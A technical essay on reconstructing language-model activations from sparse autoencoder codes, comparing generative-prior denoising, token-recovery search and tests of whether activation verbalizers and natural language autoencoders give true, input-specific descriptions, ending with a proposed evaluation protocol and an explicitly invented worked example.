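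where every average is over activations with the code z. Given z, x and s are independent, so the last term is zero. They also have the same distribution, so the first two terms are equal.

By the same argument, the average of K samples has an expected squared error 1 + 1/K times that of the posterior mean. With ten samples, the error is only 10% higher, and the spread of the samples shows how uncertain the completion is. A single sample is more realistic than the posterior mean. In the example, posterior means all lie on a line, while samples have the same variances and correlation as real activations.

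All of this assumes the prior is correct. If its mean for a given code is wrong, the expected error of both the mean and the sample increases by the squared length of that mistake.

Even a perfect prior makes some reconstructions worse. For x = (1, −0.5), the SAE returns (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. The posterior mean is (1, 0.8), with a squared error of 1.3² = 1.69. This activation is unusual, because its second coordinate is more than two standard deviations below its expected value given the first. In this example, the posterior mean cuts the average error by 64%, but it does worse than the SAE on about 31% of activations, usually by a smaller margin than here.

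The code doesn't show which activations these are, since (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.8) have the same code. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* suggests that a high diffusion loss might indicate an unusual activation, but computing that loss requires the activation itself. A prior is therefore least reliable for researchers looking for rare behavior. If a model has an unusual internal state that the SAE doesn't capture, the prior will replace it with whatever normally accompanies that code.

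The example may also overstate how useful the prior is in practice, because a decoder direction of (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0) would return the posterior mean without a generative model, and ordinary SAE training would probably find that direction. If the trained decoder minimizes squared error for its encoder, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every latent, so only a nonlinear function of the code can reduce it.

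Even a decoder that needs no correcting can produce reconstructions shorter than the activations. When the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction, the average squared lengths of the two, measured from the mean, add up to the activation's. At an FVU of 0.2, the reconstruction therefore has about √0.8, or 89%, of the activation's length.

### Add noise to the SAE output and remove it

The simplest procedure needs only a GLP and a pretrained SAE. It starts from the SAE output, mixes in some noise, and runs the denoiser:

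```
y = (SAE(x) − mean) / std
v = (1 − t₀)·y + t₀·noise
for each step from t to t′, from t₀ down to 0:
    v = v + (t′ − t)·û(v, t)
return v·std + mean
```

Here mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, and û is the denoiser. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* applies this algorithm, adapted from an image-editing method called SDEdit, to steered activations. Applying the algorithm to an SAE reconstruction instead changes only the input.

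The main choice is the noise level t₀. Too little noise leaves the SAE's error in place, while too much also hides the part the SAE got right, so the denoiser loses the code and returns a realistic activation that may have little to do with x. Relative to the signal, the noise has variance (t₀ / (1 − t₀))² per coordinate. If the SAE's FVU is 0.2 in standardized coordinates, the noise variance matches that of the SAE error at t₀ = 0.31 and is five times as large at t₀ = 0.5.

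In the two-coordinate example, this can make the reconstruction much worse. With a perfect denoiser, many small steps and t₀ = 0.5, the SAE output (1, 0) becomes about (0.61, 0.20) on average, and the FVU rises from 0.50 to 0.84. At t₀ = 0.2 the FVU is 0.51, still slightly worse than leaving the SAE output unchanged.

The denoiser does poorly because it learned to remove Gaussian noise from every coordinate, and SAE errors are not that kind of noise. It treats the second coordinate's zero as a noisy measurement, although the SAE provides no information about that coordinate. It also changes the first coordinate, which was exactly right. Real SAE errors are spread over many directions, so the damage might be smaller, but the procedure still wrongly treats them as Gaussian noise.

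The number of steps matters less. In the example at t₀ = 0.2, a single step to t = 0 lowers the FVU to 0.48 but returns an average instead of a realistic vector.

A related steering method gives some idea of how quickly the benefit of extra steps levels off. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that moves an activation in several steps so that the model writes about a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the method scored 0.837 with one step, 1.015 with three and 1.020 with ten. But their network isn't a prior, so a GLP may need more steps.

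### Guide the denoiser toward the code

A second procedure starts from pure noise and uses the code throughout. At every step, it estimates the finished activation, measures how far this estimate is from having the code z, and corrects the direction of the next step:

```
v = noise
for each step from t to t′, from just below 1 down to 0:
    u = û(v, t)
    guess = (v − t·u)·std + mean
    g = gradient of L(guess) with respect to v
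    v = v + (t′ − t)·(u + w·t/(1 − t)·g)
return v·std + mean
```

The guess follows from the mixing formula, because subtracting t times the velocity from the noisy vector gives the activation. The factor t/(1 − t) comes from applying Bayes' rule to the velocity. L is the mismatch defined earlier, and w is now the guidance weight.

L uses the encoder's values before σ sets any of them to zero. Encoding the guess fully and comparing the result with z would be simpler, but it would give the denoiser too little guidance. If a latent should be active but the encoder sets it to zero for the current guess, a small change in the guess still leaves it at zero, so the gradient is zero too.

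If w is too small, the result is realistic but doesn't match the code. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the code gives x₁ = 1. With w = 0.5, the ideal posterior mean is (0.5, 0.4), so x₁ is recovered at only half its known value. With w = 50, the mean is about (0.99, 0.79).

If w is too large, the corrections can outweigh the denoiser. A single step may then overshoot, or the procedure may end at a vector that satisfies the encoder's equations but doesn't resemble any real activation. Smaller steps help reduce overshooting but require more computation.

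The guess also introduces error because it is an average over all the activations that fit the noisy vector. Suppose half of these activate one latent strongly and the other half activate another. In the average, both latents may fall below their thresholds, so L is high even though many of the activations may fit the code well. The guidance is therefore only approximate, especially early on, when many different activations fit the noisy vector.

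Guidance is also slower than plain denoising, because computing g requires a backward pass through the denoiser at every step.

One could instead leave the denoiser's steps unchanged and search for a starting noise vector that leads to an activation with the right code. Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, study this kind of search for image generators and note that it is generally non-convex, so gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution. They also prove that the solution is unique under certain conditions on the sparsity of the generator's layers, but their theorem covers ReLU networks and assumes that the whole output is known. An SAE code specifies only part of the output, so many starting vectors would fit it. Picking one without regard to its probability would lose the main benefit of the prior.

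### Train a denoiser on codes

The third procedure trains a new denoiser that receives the code as an extra input:

```
training, for each recorded activation x:
    z = code of x
    draw random noise ε and a random t
    adjust û to reduce ‖û((1 − t)·x + t·ε, t, z) − (ε − x)‖²

completion of a code z:
    v = noise
    for each step from t to t′, from 1 down to 0:
        v = v + (t′ − t)·û(v, t, z)
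    return v
```

As before, x is in standardized coordinates. Training pairs are easy to get, since running the SAE on any recorded activation gives its code. The network could receive SAE(x) instead of z, which is a much longer input with 131,072 latents.

This approach avoids the problems of the other two. The denoiser learns what the SAE leaves out, so it doesn't treat the SAE error as Gaussian noise, and it needs no guidance weight. It can also produce both kinds of completion. At t = 1 its input contains no information about x except the code, so one full step from pure noise returns the posterior mean. Taking many small steps instead returns a posterior sample.

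Anyone who wants only the mean can train the simpler baseline network suggested earlier. Unlike the linear map of Engels and colleagues, that network takes only z as input.

However, each SAE requires its own denoiser, which is reliable only for codes like those in its training data. The denoiser may learn little about what accompanies a rare latent, since a latent that fires on one token in a million appears only about 1,000 times in a billion activations. It may also fail on edited codes. If two latents always rise and fall together in real text and a researcher turns one off, the edited code is unlike any in the training data, so the denoiser's output may not reflect the edit or may be arbitrary.

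The closest published model is UniSteer, by Shi and colleagues, a flow-matching model that learned to generate activations from a plain-language description instead of an SAE code. On a concept-steering test with Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best competing method. On Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 0.36, compared with 0.42 for a method trained separately for each concept.

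UniSteer's edits also depend on the token's position. When the description required a response to start in a certain way, the edits pointed most clearly in the corresponding direction at the first tokens. But the tests measured only steering and classification. A code with 50 exact values is far more specific than a description such as "Be helpful", which fits many activations, and we don't know how accurately a model of this kind would follow such a code.

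*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* suggests conditioning the GLP on the clean activation, so that steering wouldn't have to destroy some of the activation's details with noise. Someone who no longer has the clean activation could condition the GLP on the SAE's code instead.

### Denoised SAE steering

The closest experiment to these procedures is a steering test in the same paper. Steering with an SAE means adding a multiple of one latent's dictionary direction to the activation, so that the model writes more about whatever the latent represents. A small multiple has little effect, and a large one makes the text repetitive or incoherent. The paper tests whether denoising the steered activation improves this trade-off.

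The researchers chose 500 random latents from a Llama Scope SAE and ran Llama8B on five instructions for each. The steering pushes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the average activation length of 11.6. They denoised each steered activation from t₀ = 0.5 in 20 steps. Another language model then scored the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it matched a published description of the latent.

With denoising, the text matched the latent's description better at a given level of fluency than with SAE steering alone. The GLP produced similar improvements when steering the instruction-tuned model toward three personas, although the GLP was trained on the base model's activations.

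They conclude that SAE steering fails partly because it produces unrealistic activations. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that a prior can recover a missing activation, because the test differs from that task in two important ways.

First, the procedure added a direction to the real activation, so its starting point still contained the original SAE error, which someone with only the code wouldn't have. The paper's comparison of added loss has the same limitation.

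Second, nobody knows what the activation should have been after the push, so the judge could assess only the text. In one of the paper's examples, the latent represented proper nouns and significant dates, and the prompt asked for the solution to a cubic equation. With SAE steering alone, the model listed multiple-choice answers. After denoising, it wrote a fictional history of the equation, in which a computer finally solved it in 1994–1995. This text fits the latent's description much better, but we can't infer from it what activation the prompt originally produced.

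Jin and colleagues' results are further evidence that steering well doesn't require recovering real activations. They train their network to lower the language model's loss on the desired text, and nothing in the training rewards realistic activations. Yet on Gemma-2-2B the network scored 1.025 for concepts seen in training, compared with 0.731 for asking for the concept in the prompt and 0.151 for SAE steering.

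The steering pushes were also much larger than a typical SAE error. In a separate test on Llama1B, the GLP helped most when the push was at least as long as the activation. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 has an error about 45% as long as the activation, so the GLP may help less with SAE errors than it did with steering.

### Recover the tokens instead

A researcher who has the codes for every position in a text could recover x in a different way, by finding the tokens and rerunning the model, since the activation depends only on the model and the tokens. The method is a variation on SipIt, which recovers a prompt from its exact hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* doesn't test it on SAE outputs, and nobody else seems to have done so, which makes this a proposal too.

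Like SipIt, the search tests candidate tokens one position at a time. But it compares each candidate's state with SAE(xₜ), which the code provides, and keeps the token from the whole vocabulary whose state is closest, instead of stopping at the first match.

This works whenever the SAE error is shorter than half the distance from the true state to its nearest rival. Let x be the true state, r = SAE(x) the reconstruction, and h the state of some wrong token. If ‖x − r‖ = e and every h is at least δ from x, the triangle inequality gives

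‖r − h‖ ≥ ‖x − h‖ − ‖x − r‖ ≥ δ − e

If e is less than δ/2, then δ − e is greater than e, so r is closer to x than to any rival.

Suppose the true state is (3, 4, 1), the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0) and the only rival is (3, 4, −2). The error is 1, which is less than half the distance of 3 between the true state and the rival, so the condition holds and the search picks the right token. If the rival is instead (3, 4, −0.5), half the distance is only 0.75, so the condition fails. The search then picks the rival, which is 0.5 from the reconstruction.

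If the search recovers every token, rerunning the model on those tokens returns x exactly, even though the search used only SAE(x). The continuous procedures can recover x exactly only by chance.

This condition is less strict than the one in SipIt's theorem, which uses the smallest distance between any two candidates. If the candidates' states lie on a line at 0, 10 and 10.5, and the true one is at 0, SipIt's guarantee allows an error of up to 0.25. Searching for the nearest candidate allows an error of up to 5, because only distances from the true state matter. But the search has to test the whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, at every position.

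Even so, real SAE errors may be too large for this guarantee. With an average activation length of 11.6 and an FVU of 0.2, a typical error in the middle of Llama8B has a length of about 5, if the mean activation is small. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* found a smallest distance of 0.129 between two prompts in that model's middle layer. That is the minimum over about 5 billion pairs of prompts, so most competing prompts will be much further away. A researcher would have to measure how far away they are after a typical prefix.

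Like SipIt's, this is a worst-case condition, so the search may still succeed when the error is larger. It could fail if the SAE drops the information that separates two similar tokens, such as whether a word has a capital letter.

### Compare codes with codes

A better way to compare the candidates is to pass each one's state h through the SAE too, then compare SAE(h), rather than h, with SAE(x), or compare the two codes directly. The right token gives the state x, and therefore exactly the code z, so an SAE error of any size no longer counts against that token.

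The search can now fail only if a wrong token has the same code. This happens in the toy case, where (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −0.5) share the code (0, 0, 5, 0). With dozens of active latents and precise values, an exact match between two different states should be rare, but the injectivity theorem doesn't rule it out, because it applies to the model's states, not to their SAE codes. For example, two tokens that activate no latents have the same code.

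Exact codes also make the search much faster. The researcher can test tokens in order of the language model's next-token probabilities, starting with the most likely, and stop at the first match, so predictable tokens should take only a few tests.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no decoder can remove the spread among activations with the same code, because that result applies to the code of a single position. Codes from earlier positions add information, and if they determine the tokens, no uncertainty about x remains. A GLP can't use this information because it models each token's activation separately.

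Like SipIt, the search needs the language model's weights and a record that starts at the first position. It also assumes that some text produced the codes. Edited codes may not match any text, so the continuous procedures are still the natural choice for them.

### Add a language-model prior

In practice, the stored codes may be inexact. Someone may have rounded the values to save space, or kept only the strongest latents. The right token then no longer matches perfectly, and the language model's next-token probabilities can help choose among the close candidates. If the discrepancies are Gaussian with a variance of σ² in each coordinate, the most probable token is the one with the highest

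score(v) = ln P(v | earlier tokens) − d(v)² / (2σ²)

Here d(v) is the distance between the stored reconstruction and the candidate's reconstruction. The same formula works for the simpler search that compares states, with the SAE error treated as the noise.

Suppose one token has a prior probability of 0.6 and a squared distance of 4, and another has a prior probability of 0.1 and a squared distance of 1. The first is more probable under the prior but fits the evidence less well.

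| Noise variance σ² | Score of the first token | Score of the second token | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.51 − 2 = −2.51 | −2.30 − 0.5 = −2.80 | First |
| 0.5 | −0.51 − 4 = −4.51 | −2.30 − 1 = −3.30 | Second |

The choice changes at a variance σ² of about 0.84, so a researcher has to estimate σ² from data, for example by comparing stored and exact values on text whose tokens are known.

A single variance is probably too simple for the SAE error, which is larger in some directions than in others. If the error is modeled as spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, σ² is tiny, and small differences in distance outweigh the prior. Using the covariance matrix of real SAE errors would give less weight to directions where the SAE is often wrong.

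The language-model prior has the same weakness as a prior on activations, because it favors ordinary text. If a prompt contains a random password or a deliberate misspelling and the evidence is weak, the search may replace it with a common word. But a wrong token is easier to notice than a wrong activation, because it changes the model's states at later positions, and the codes there will usually fit badly whichever token the search tries next.

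The search should therefore keep several candidate texts instead of committing to the best token at each position. With ten texts, for example, it would extend each by every plausible next token, add up each extended text's scores over all positions, and keep the ten best. It can then still choose an unlikely but correct token if the codes at later positions rule out the more common word.

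## Check what a successful reconstruction shows

Unlike a search over tokens, a completed activation comes with no built-in check, and neither does a written description. Someone who calls one of them successful may be making any of four claims:

- The output is close to this activation.
- It has the same effect on the language model.
- It looks like a typical activation.
- The account of its content is true.

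Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first is 10 for English text and −10 for French, the second is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement, and the third is always 0. All four combinations of language and sentence type are equally common, and later layers use only the second coordinate. The true activation comes from an English question, so it is (10, 1, 0).

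| Output and account | Close | Same effect | Typical | True account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1, 0), "English" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| (−10, 1, 0), "a question" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (10, 1, 2), "an English question" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| (10, 1, 0), "a French question" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The variance of these activations is 101, so the squared error of 4 in the top row is an FVU of only 4%, yet the model would treat the question as a statement.

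FVU measures closeness, KL divergence measures the effect on the model, and the Fréchet distance measures typicality, but there is no comparable measure of whether a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. By that standard, "a French question" contains one true claim and one false one.

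### What the activation adds to the input text

A true description may still contain only what a reader of the prompt would already know. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods for this problem. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

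Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) both feed activations from a target model into a second model, the verbalizer, which then answers a question. Patchscopes uses the activation at one token and needs no training when the two models are the same. LIT uses the activations at every token and fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

The first experiment used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no activations. These are average accuracies over six kinds of question:

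| Method | Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations at all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation at one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No verbalization | Input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the plain model on average. Patchscopes did worst even though its scoring was generous. The researchers ran it once for each layer of the verbalizer and counted it as correct if any of the outputs contained the correct answer.

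A verbalizer never sees the input text, but it might work out the text from the activations and then answer from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained inverters on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input text from Llama's layer 15 activations, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary copy of Llama. This method matched LIT's average of 0.64 when the inverter had activations from every token. With only one token's activation, the recovered text was less accurate, and the method averaged about 0.3 with the better inverter, somewhat below Patchscopes.

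The paper adds that inversion always wins when the verbalizers are also limited to layer 15, but LIT limited to that layer answered 83% of the questions about athletes' sports, compared with 76% for the recovered text, and was also ahead on athletes' positions. The experiment shows that activations contain enough of the text to answer most of these questions, but not that verbalizers answer them by recovering the text.

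The remaining experiments used facts that only one of the two models knew. The researchers invented people with a home country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target model on their biographies. In one version the attributes fit the person's name, so a model could guess them. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version they shuffled the attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version the names and attributes were both made up, and both methods scored zero on everything.

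The zeros could also have occurred because the target's activations didn't contain the attributes in an easily extractable form. On a larger set of made-up people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a linear probe on the activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts and left the target model unchanged, so a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. Patchscopes scored 0.24 to 0.50, and LIT scored 0.12 to 0.45. Averaged over the six attributes, both did about as well as when the target was also trained on the facts.

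These results come from models with about 8 billion parameters and verbalizers other than natural language autoencoders (NLAs), but related methods have the same problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examines models fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, and attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the model paraphrases nearby text that it has decoded from the activation. However, Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered secret words that models had learned through fine-tuning, so a verbalizer could not have found those words in the prompt.

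These results suggest an input-only control for any method that reads activations:

1. Give the reader the input text and the question, and record its score.
2. Give the same reader the activation and the question, and record its score again.
3. Credit the activation only with the difference.

A difference of zero doesn't prove that the activation contains nothing more than the text, because the text alone may be enough to answer the question. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that a reader with both the text and the activation can beat a reader of the text alone only on questions that the text leaves open. The paper proposes creating such questions by steering a model in two different directions on the same transcript. A reader of the transcript alone must then guess which steering the model received, so any accuracy above chance comes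 from the activation.

For an SAE completion, the code takes the place of the input text. A completion method given only the code computes its output from the code and random noise, so the output can't contain information about x that the code lacks. If a description of the completion mentions a detail that the code doesn't support, that detail came from the prior or from the describer.

### Identification is easier than explanation

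Even a description that depends on the activation may identify it without explaining what the model is computing. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten independent yes-or-no facts about the text could be enough, such as whether it is in English or whether the last token is a comma.

In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Slava Chalnev (2026) ran such a retrieval test on a method he developed independently of Anthropic's NLAs. His decoder describes an activation from the middle of Qwen3-8B in up to 128 tokens, and his encoder turns the description back into a vector. For each of 1,000 activations, he checked which of the 1,000 lay closest to the reconstructed vector. The original was the closest 95.7% of the time and among the five closest 99.1% of the time.

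He then tested how much the descriptions revealed. GPT-5 read each description and answered a yes-or-no question about the text, while a linear probe answered the same question from the activation itself. These are the accuracies for activations at the last token:

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
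| Is the text about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5%, still well below the probe's. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe always predicted the answer's first digit correctly from the activation. The descriptions never gave the full answer and mentioned the right first digit only 52% of the time.

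The comparison favors the probes, because each was trained on its own question, while the decoder had to write a general description. It shows omissions more clearly than falsehoods, but the descriptions contained both. For a story in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one described Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the retrieval result mostly confirms that the round trip works, "not that the descriptions are good".

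*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* directly tests whether training for reconstruction favors true descriptions. The researchers trained two natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B. They warm-started the first on Claude's summaries of the text, as is usual, and the second on summaries in which they had told Claude to make every statement false. After reinforcement learning, the first NLA explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 68%. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims to be true of the text and 0.7% of the second's.

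One likely reason is that Claude's false summaries still quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so a single true detail may account for most of the score. These NLAs were small and were trained on little data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 described the general theme correctly 64% of the time, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

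Two papers from October 2026 develop the distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it. Denamganaï tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on real conversations with chatbots. A description's score was the cosine similarity between the activation and the vector the NLA's reconstructor produced from that description. In all 320 comparisons, the NLA's description of an activation scored higher than its descriptions of other activations.

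The harder test compared each description with false versions that changed one claim but kept nearly all the wording. In one case, a conversation about trademark compliance became one about copyright compliance. The original beat the false versions only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% interval from 35 conversations, 47 to 73%, includes chance. The false versions identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

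The angles between the vectors help explain this. The reconstructed vector starts about 22 degrees from the activation. Changing one token moves it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If we treat these small angles as perpendicular lengths, the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees, an increase of 0.06. Denamganaï reports the same average increase for rivals with one false claim. Light paraphrases that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much.

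The 60.2% is hard to interpret because it depends on an assumption, which Denamganaï states, that the original description is true. If most of this NLA's claims are false, as they were for the Qwen NLAs in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?*, then many rival descriptions replace one false claim with another, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. The experiment also uses a single NLA and tests only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model intends.

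Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the argument without experiments in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They imagine a description that says an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry". If so, replacing the rest with a false account of the model's purpose could leave the score unchanged.

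An intervention can distinguish the two accounts. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier research in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers proposed that the model first represents Texas. When they replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento", which probably would not have happened if the explanation were false.

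Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to either paper, but its researchers had already conceded much of the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support their case studies with other methods, and Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, says that nobody can directly check whether an explanation is accurate.

The remaining disagreement is about cases where no other method is available. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is usually true of hidden objectives and strategic deception, the cases for which people most want the tool. They propose listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and treating claims about its role as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them.

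### A protocol for SAE completions

No published study seems to have run a full set of checks on an SAE completion. The protocol proposed here combines tests designed for other purposes.

The check requires held-out activations, which were not used to train the SAE or the prior or to choose settings such as the noise level. The researcher knows each activation x but gives the completion method only its code z. Let x̂ be the completion, e = x − SAE(x) the true error, and ê = x̂ − SAE(x) the predicted error.

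One check is to pass the completion x̂ through the SAE's encoder and compare the result with the original code z. If active latents disappear, new ones appear or values change, the method has overwritten something the SAE got right. A match doesn't show whether the method correctly recovered what the SAE left out. In the first toy case, (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, −2) both return the original code exactly.

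**Compare the predicted error with the true one.** The share of the error that the method recovers, summed over all held-out activations, is

R = 1 − Σ‖e − ê‖² / Σ‖e‖²

A perfect completion has an R of 1. The SAE's own output has an R of 0, and anything further from x than that has a negative R. The researcher should compute R for single samples and for the average of many. Since a perfect posterior sample has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean,

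R for a sample = 2 × (R for the mean) − 1

If the posterior mean recovers 30% of the error, a single sample from the exact posterior has an R of −0.4, so a negative R for single samples doesn't prove that the prior is bad. If the average of many samples also scores zero or less, the method has recovered nothing. A positive score doesn't show whether a simple network trained to predict x from z would do as well, or whether the method recovered the part of the error that affects the model's behavior.

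The researcher replaces x with x̂ in the language model and records the KL divergence. For comparison, they add to x an error of the same length as x̂ − x, but in the direction of the difference between two unrelated activations, as Lee and Heimersheim did. If x̂ causes clearly more divergence, its error lies in unusually harmful directions. A low divergence may only mean that the model's output on this prompt doesn't depend on the missing part, or that the error is too small to leave the plateau around x.

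**The swap test** replaces ê with the predicted error for a different text and repeats the measurements of distance and divergence. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, swapping the model's state while keeping the candidate concepts fixed to see whether their ranking changes. If the swapped error works as well as the original, the completion contains nothing specific to this input. The other text should have a similar code, because Denamganaï's results show that unrelated alternatives are easy to beat. A completion that passes is specific to its input, but nobody has yet explained what it contains.

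**Rare inputs need a separate score.** Suppose R is 0.4 for 99% of activations and −2 for the other 1%, and their errors are equally large. The overall R is 0.376, so the failure is easy to miss. The researcher can sort the held-out activations by the prior's loss on the true x, or by how unusual the text is. Sorting by the code isn't enough, because the SAE may have missed the unusual part. A good score on the rarest group is evidence only about the kinds of rare input in the test set.

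**Compare the spread of samples with their error.** If the prior is correct, x and a posterior sample s are independent draws from the same distribution given z. Two samples s₁ and s₂ should therefore be as far from each other, on average, as each is from the truth:

E‖s₁ − s₂‖² = E‖x − s‖²

If the left side is much smaller, the samples are more alike than they should be, and a researcher would trust them too much. But a method that ignores the code and returns random real activations also satisfies this equation, so the spread is useful only together with R. Training the prior more than once is also worthwhile. Bazzani and Mossing declined to compare NLAs on their test for invented facts because the results varied so much between random seeds.

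The protocol leaves out the Fréchet distance because it measures realism, which a prior learns to produce, so realism is the easiest of the four claims to satisfy. None of the six checks tests a written account of the completion. Testing one requires the input-only control and, for claims about what the model does with the activation, an intervention.

### An invented completion

All the numbers in this example are invented. The activation comes from a contract that requires payment in barley, and 50 latents are active. A researcher draws ten completions from a prior and measures these vectors:

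| Vector inserted into the model | Squared distance from x | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE output | 20 | 0.20 |
| Average of the ten samples | 14 | 0.15 |
| Single sample, averaged over the ten | 22 | 0.12 |
| x plus a real-difference error of equal length | 22 | 0.13 |
| Swap from a contract with a similar code | 23 | 0.13 |
| Swap from a recipe | 37 | 0.45 |

A typical sample keeps 48 of the 50 latents and adds one, so it nearly passes the re-encoding check. R is 1 − 14/20 = 0.30 for the average of the samples and 1 − 22/20 = −0.10 for a single sample. Individual samples are further from x than the SAE's output is, but they disturb the model less, and they disturb it no more than a real-difference error of the same length does.

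The swaps are less encouraging because the other contract's predicted error does almost as well as the original, though the recipe's does much worse. The prior seems to have added what contracts have in common and little that is specific to this one.

The mean squared distance between the ten samples and their average is 22 − 14 = 8. The mean squared distance between two different samples is therefore 2 × 8 × 10/9, or about 17.8, which is 0.81 times the distance of 22 between a sample and the truth. A single activation is weak evidence, but if this ratio held across the test set, the prior would be overconfident. For the average of ten samples, R is 0.35 over 1,000 held-out activations, but −0.8 over the ten activations with the highest loss under the prior.

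Finally, the researcher has an NLA describe one of the samples, and the description mentions a payment in dollars. Most contracts that produce a similar code specify money, so the description is plausible, but reading the clause shows that it is false. The researcher could reasonably use the sample as a realistic stand-in for the activation of an ordinary contract, but not to find out what this contract says.
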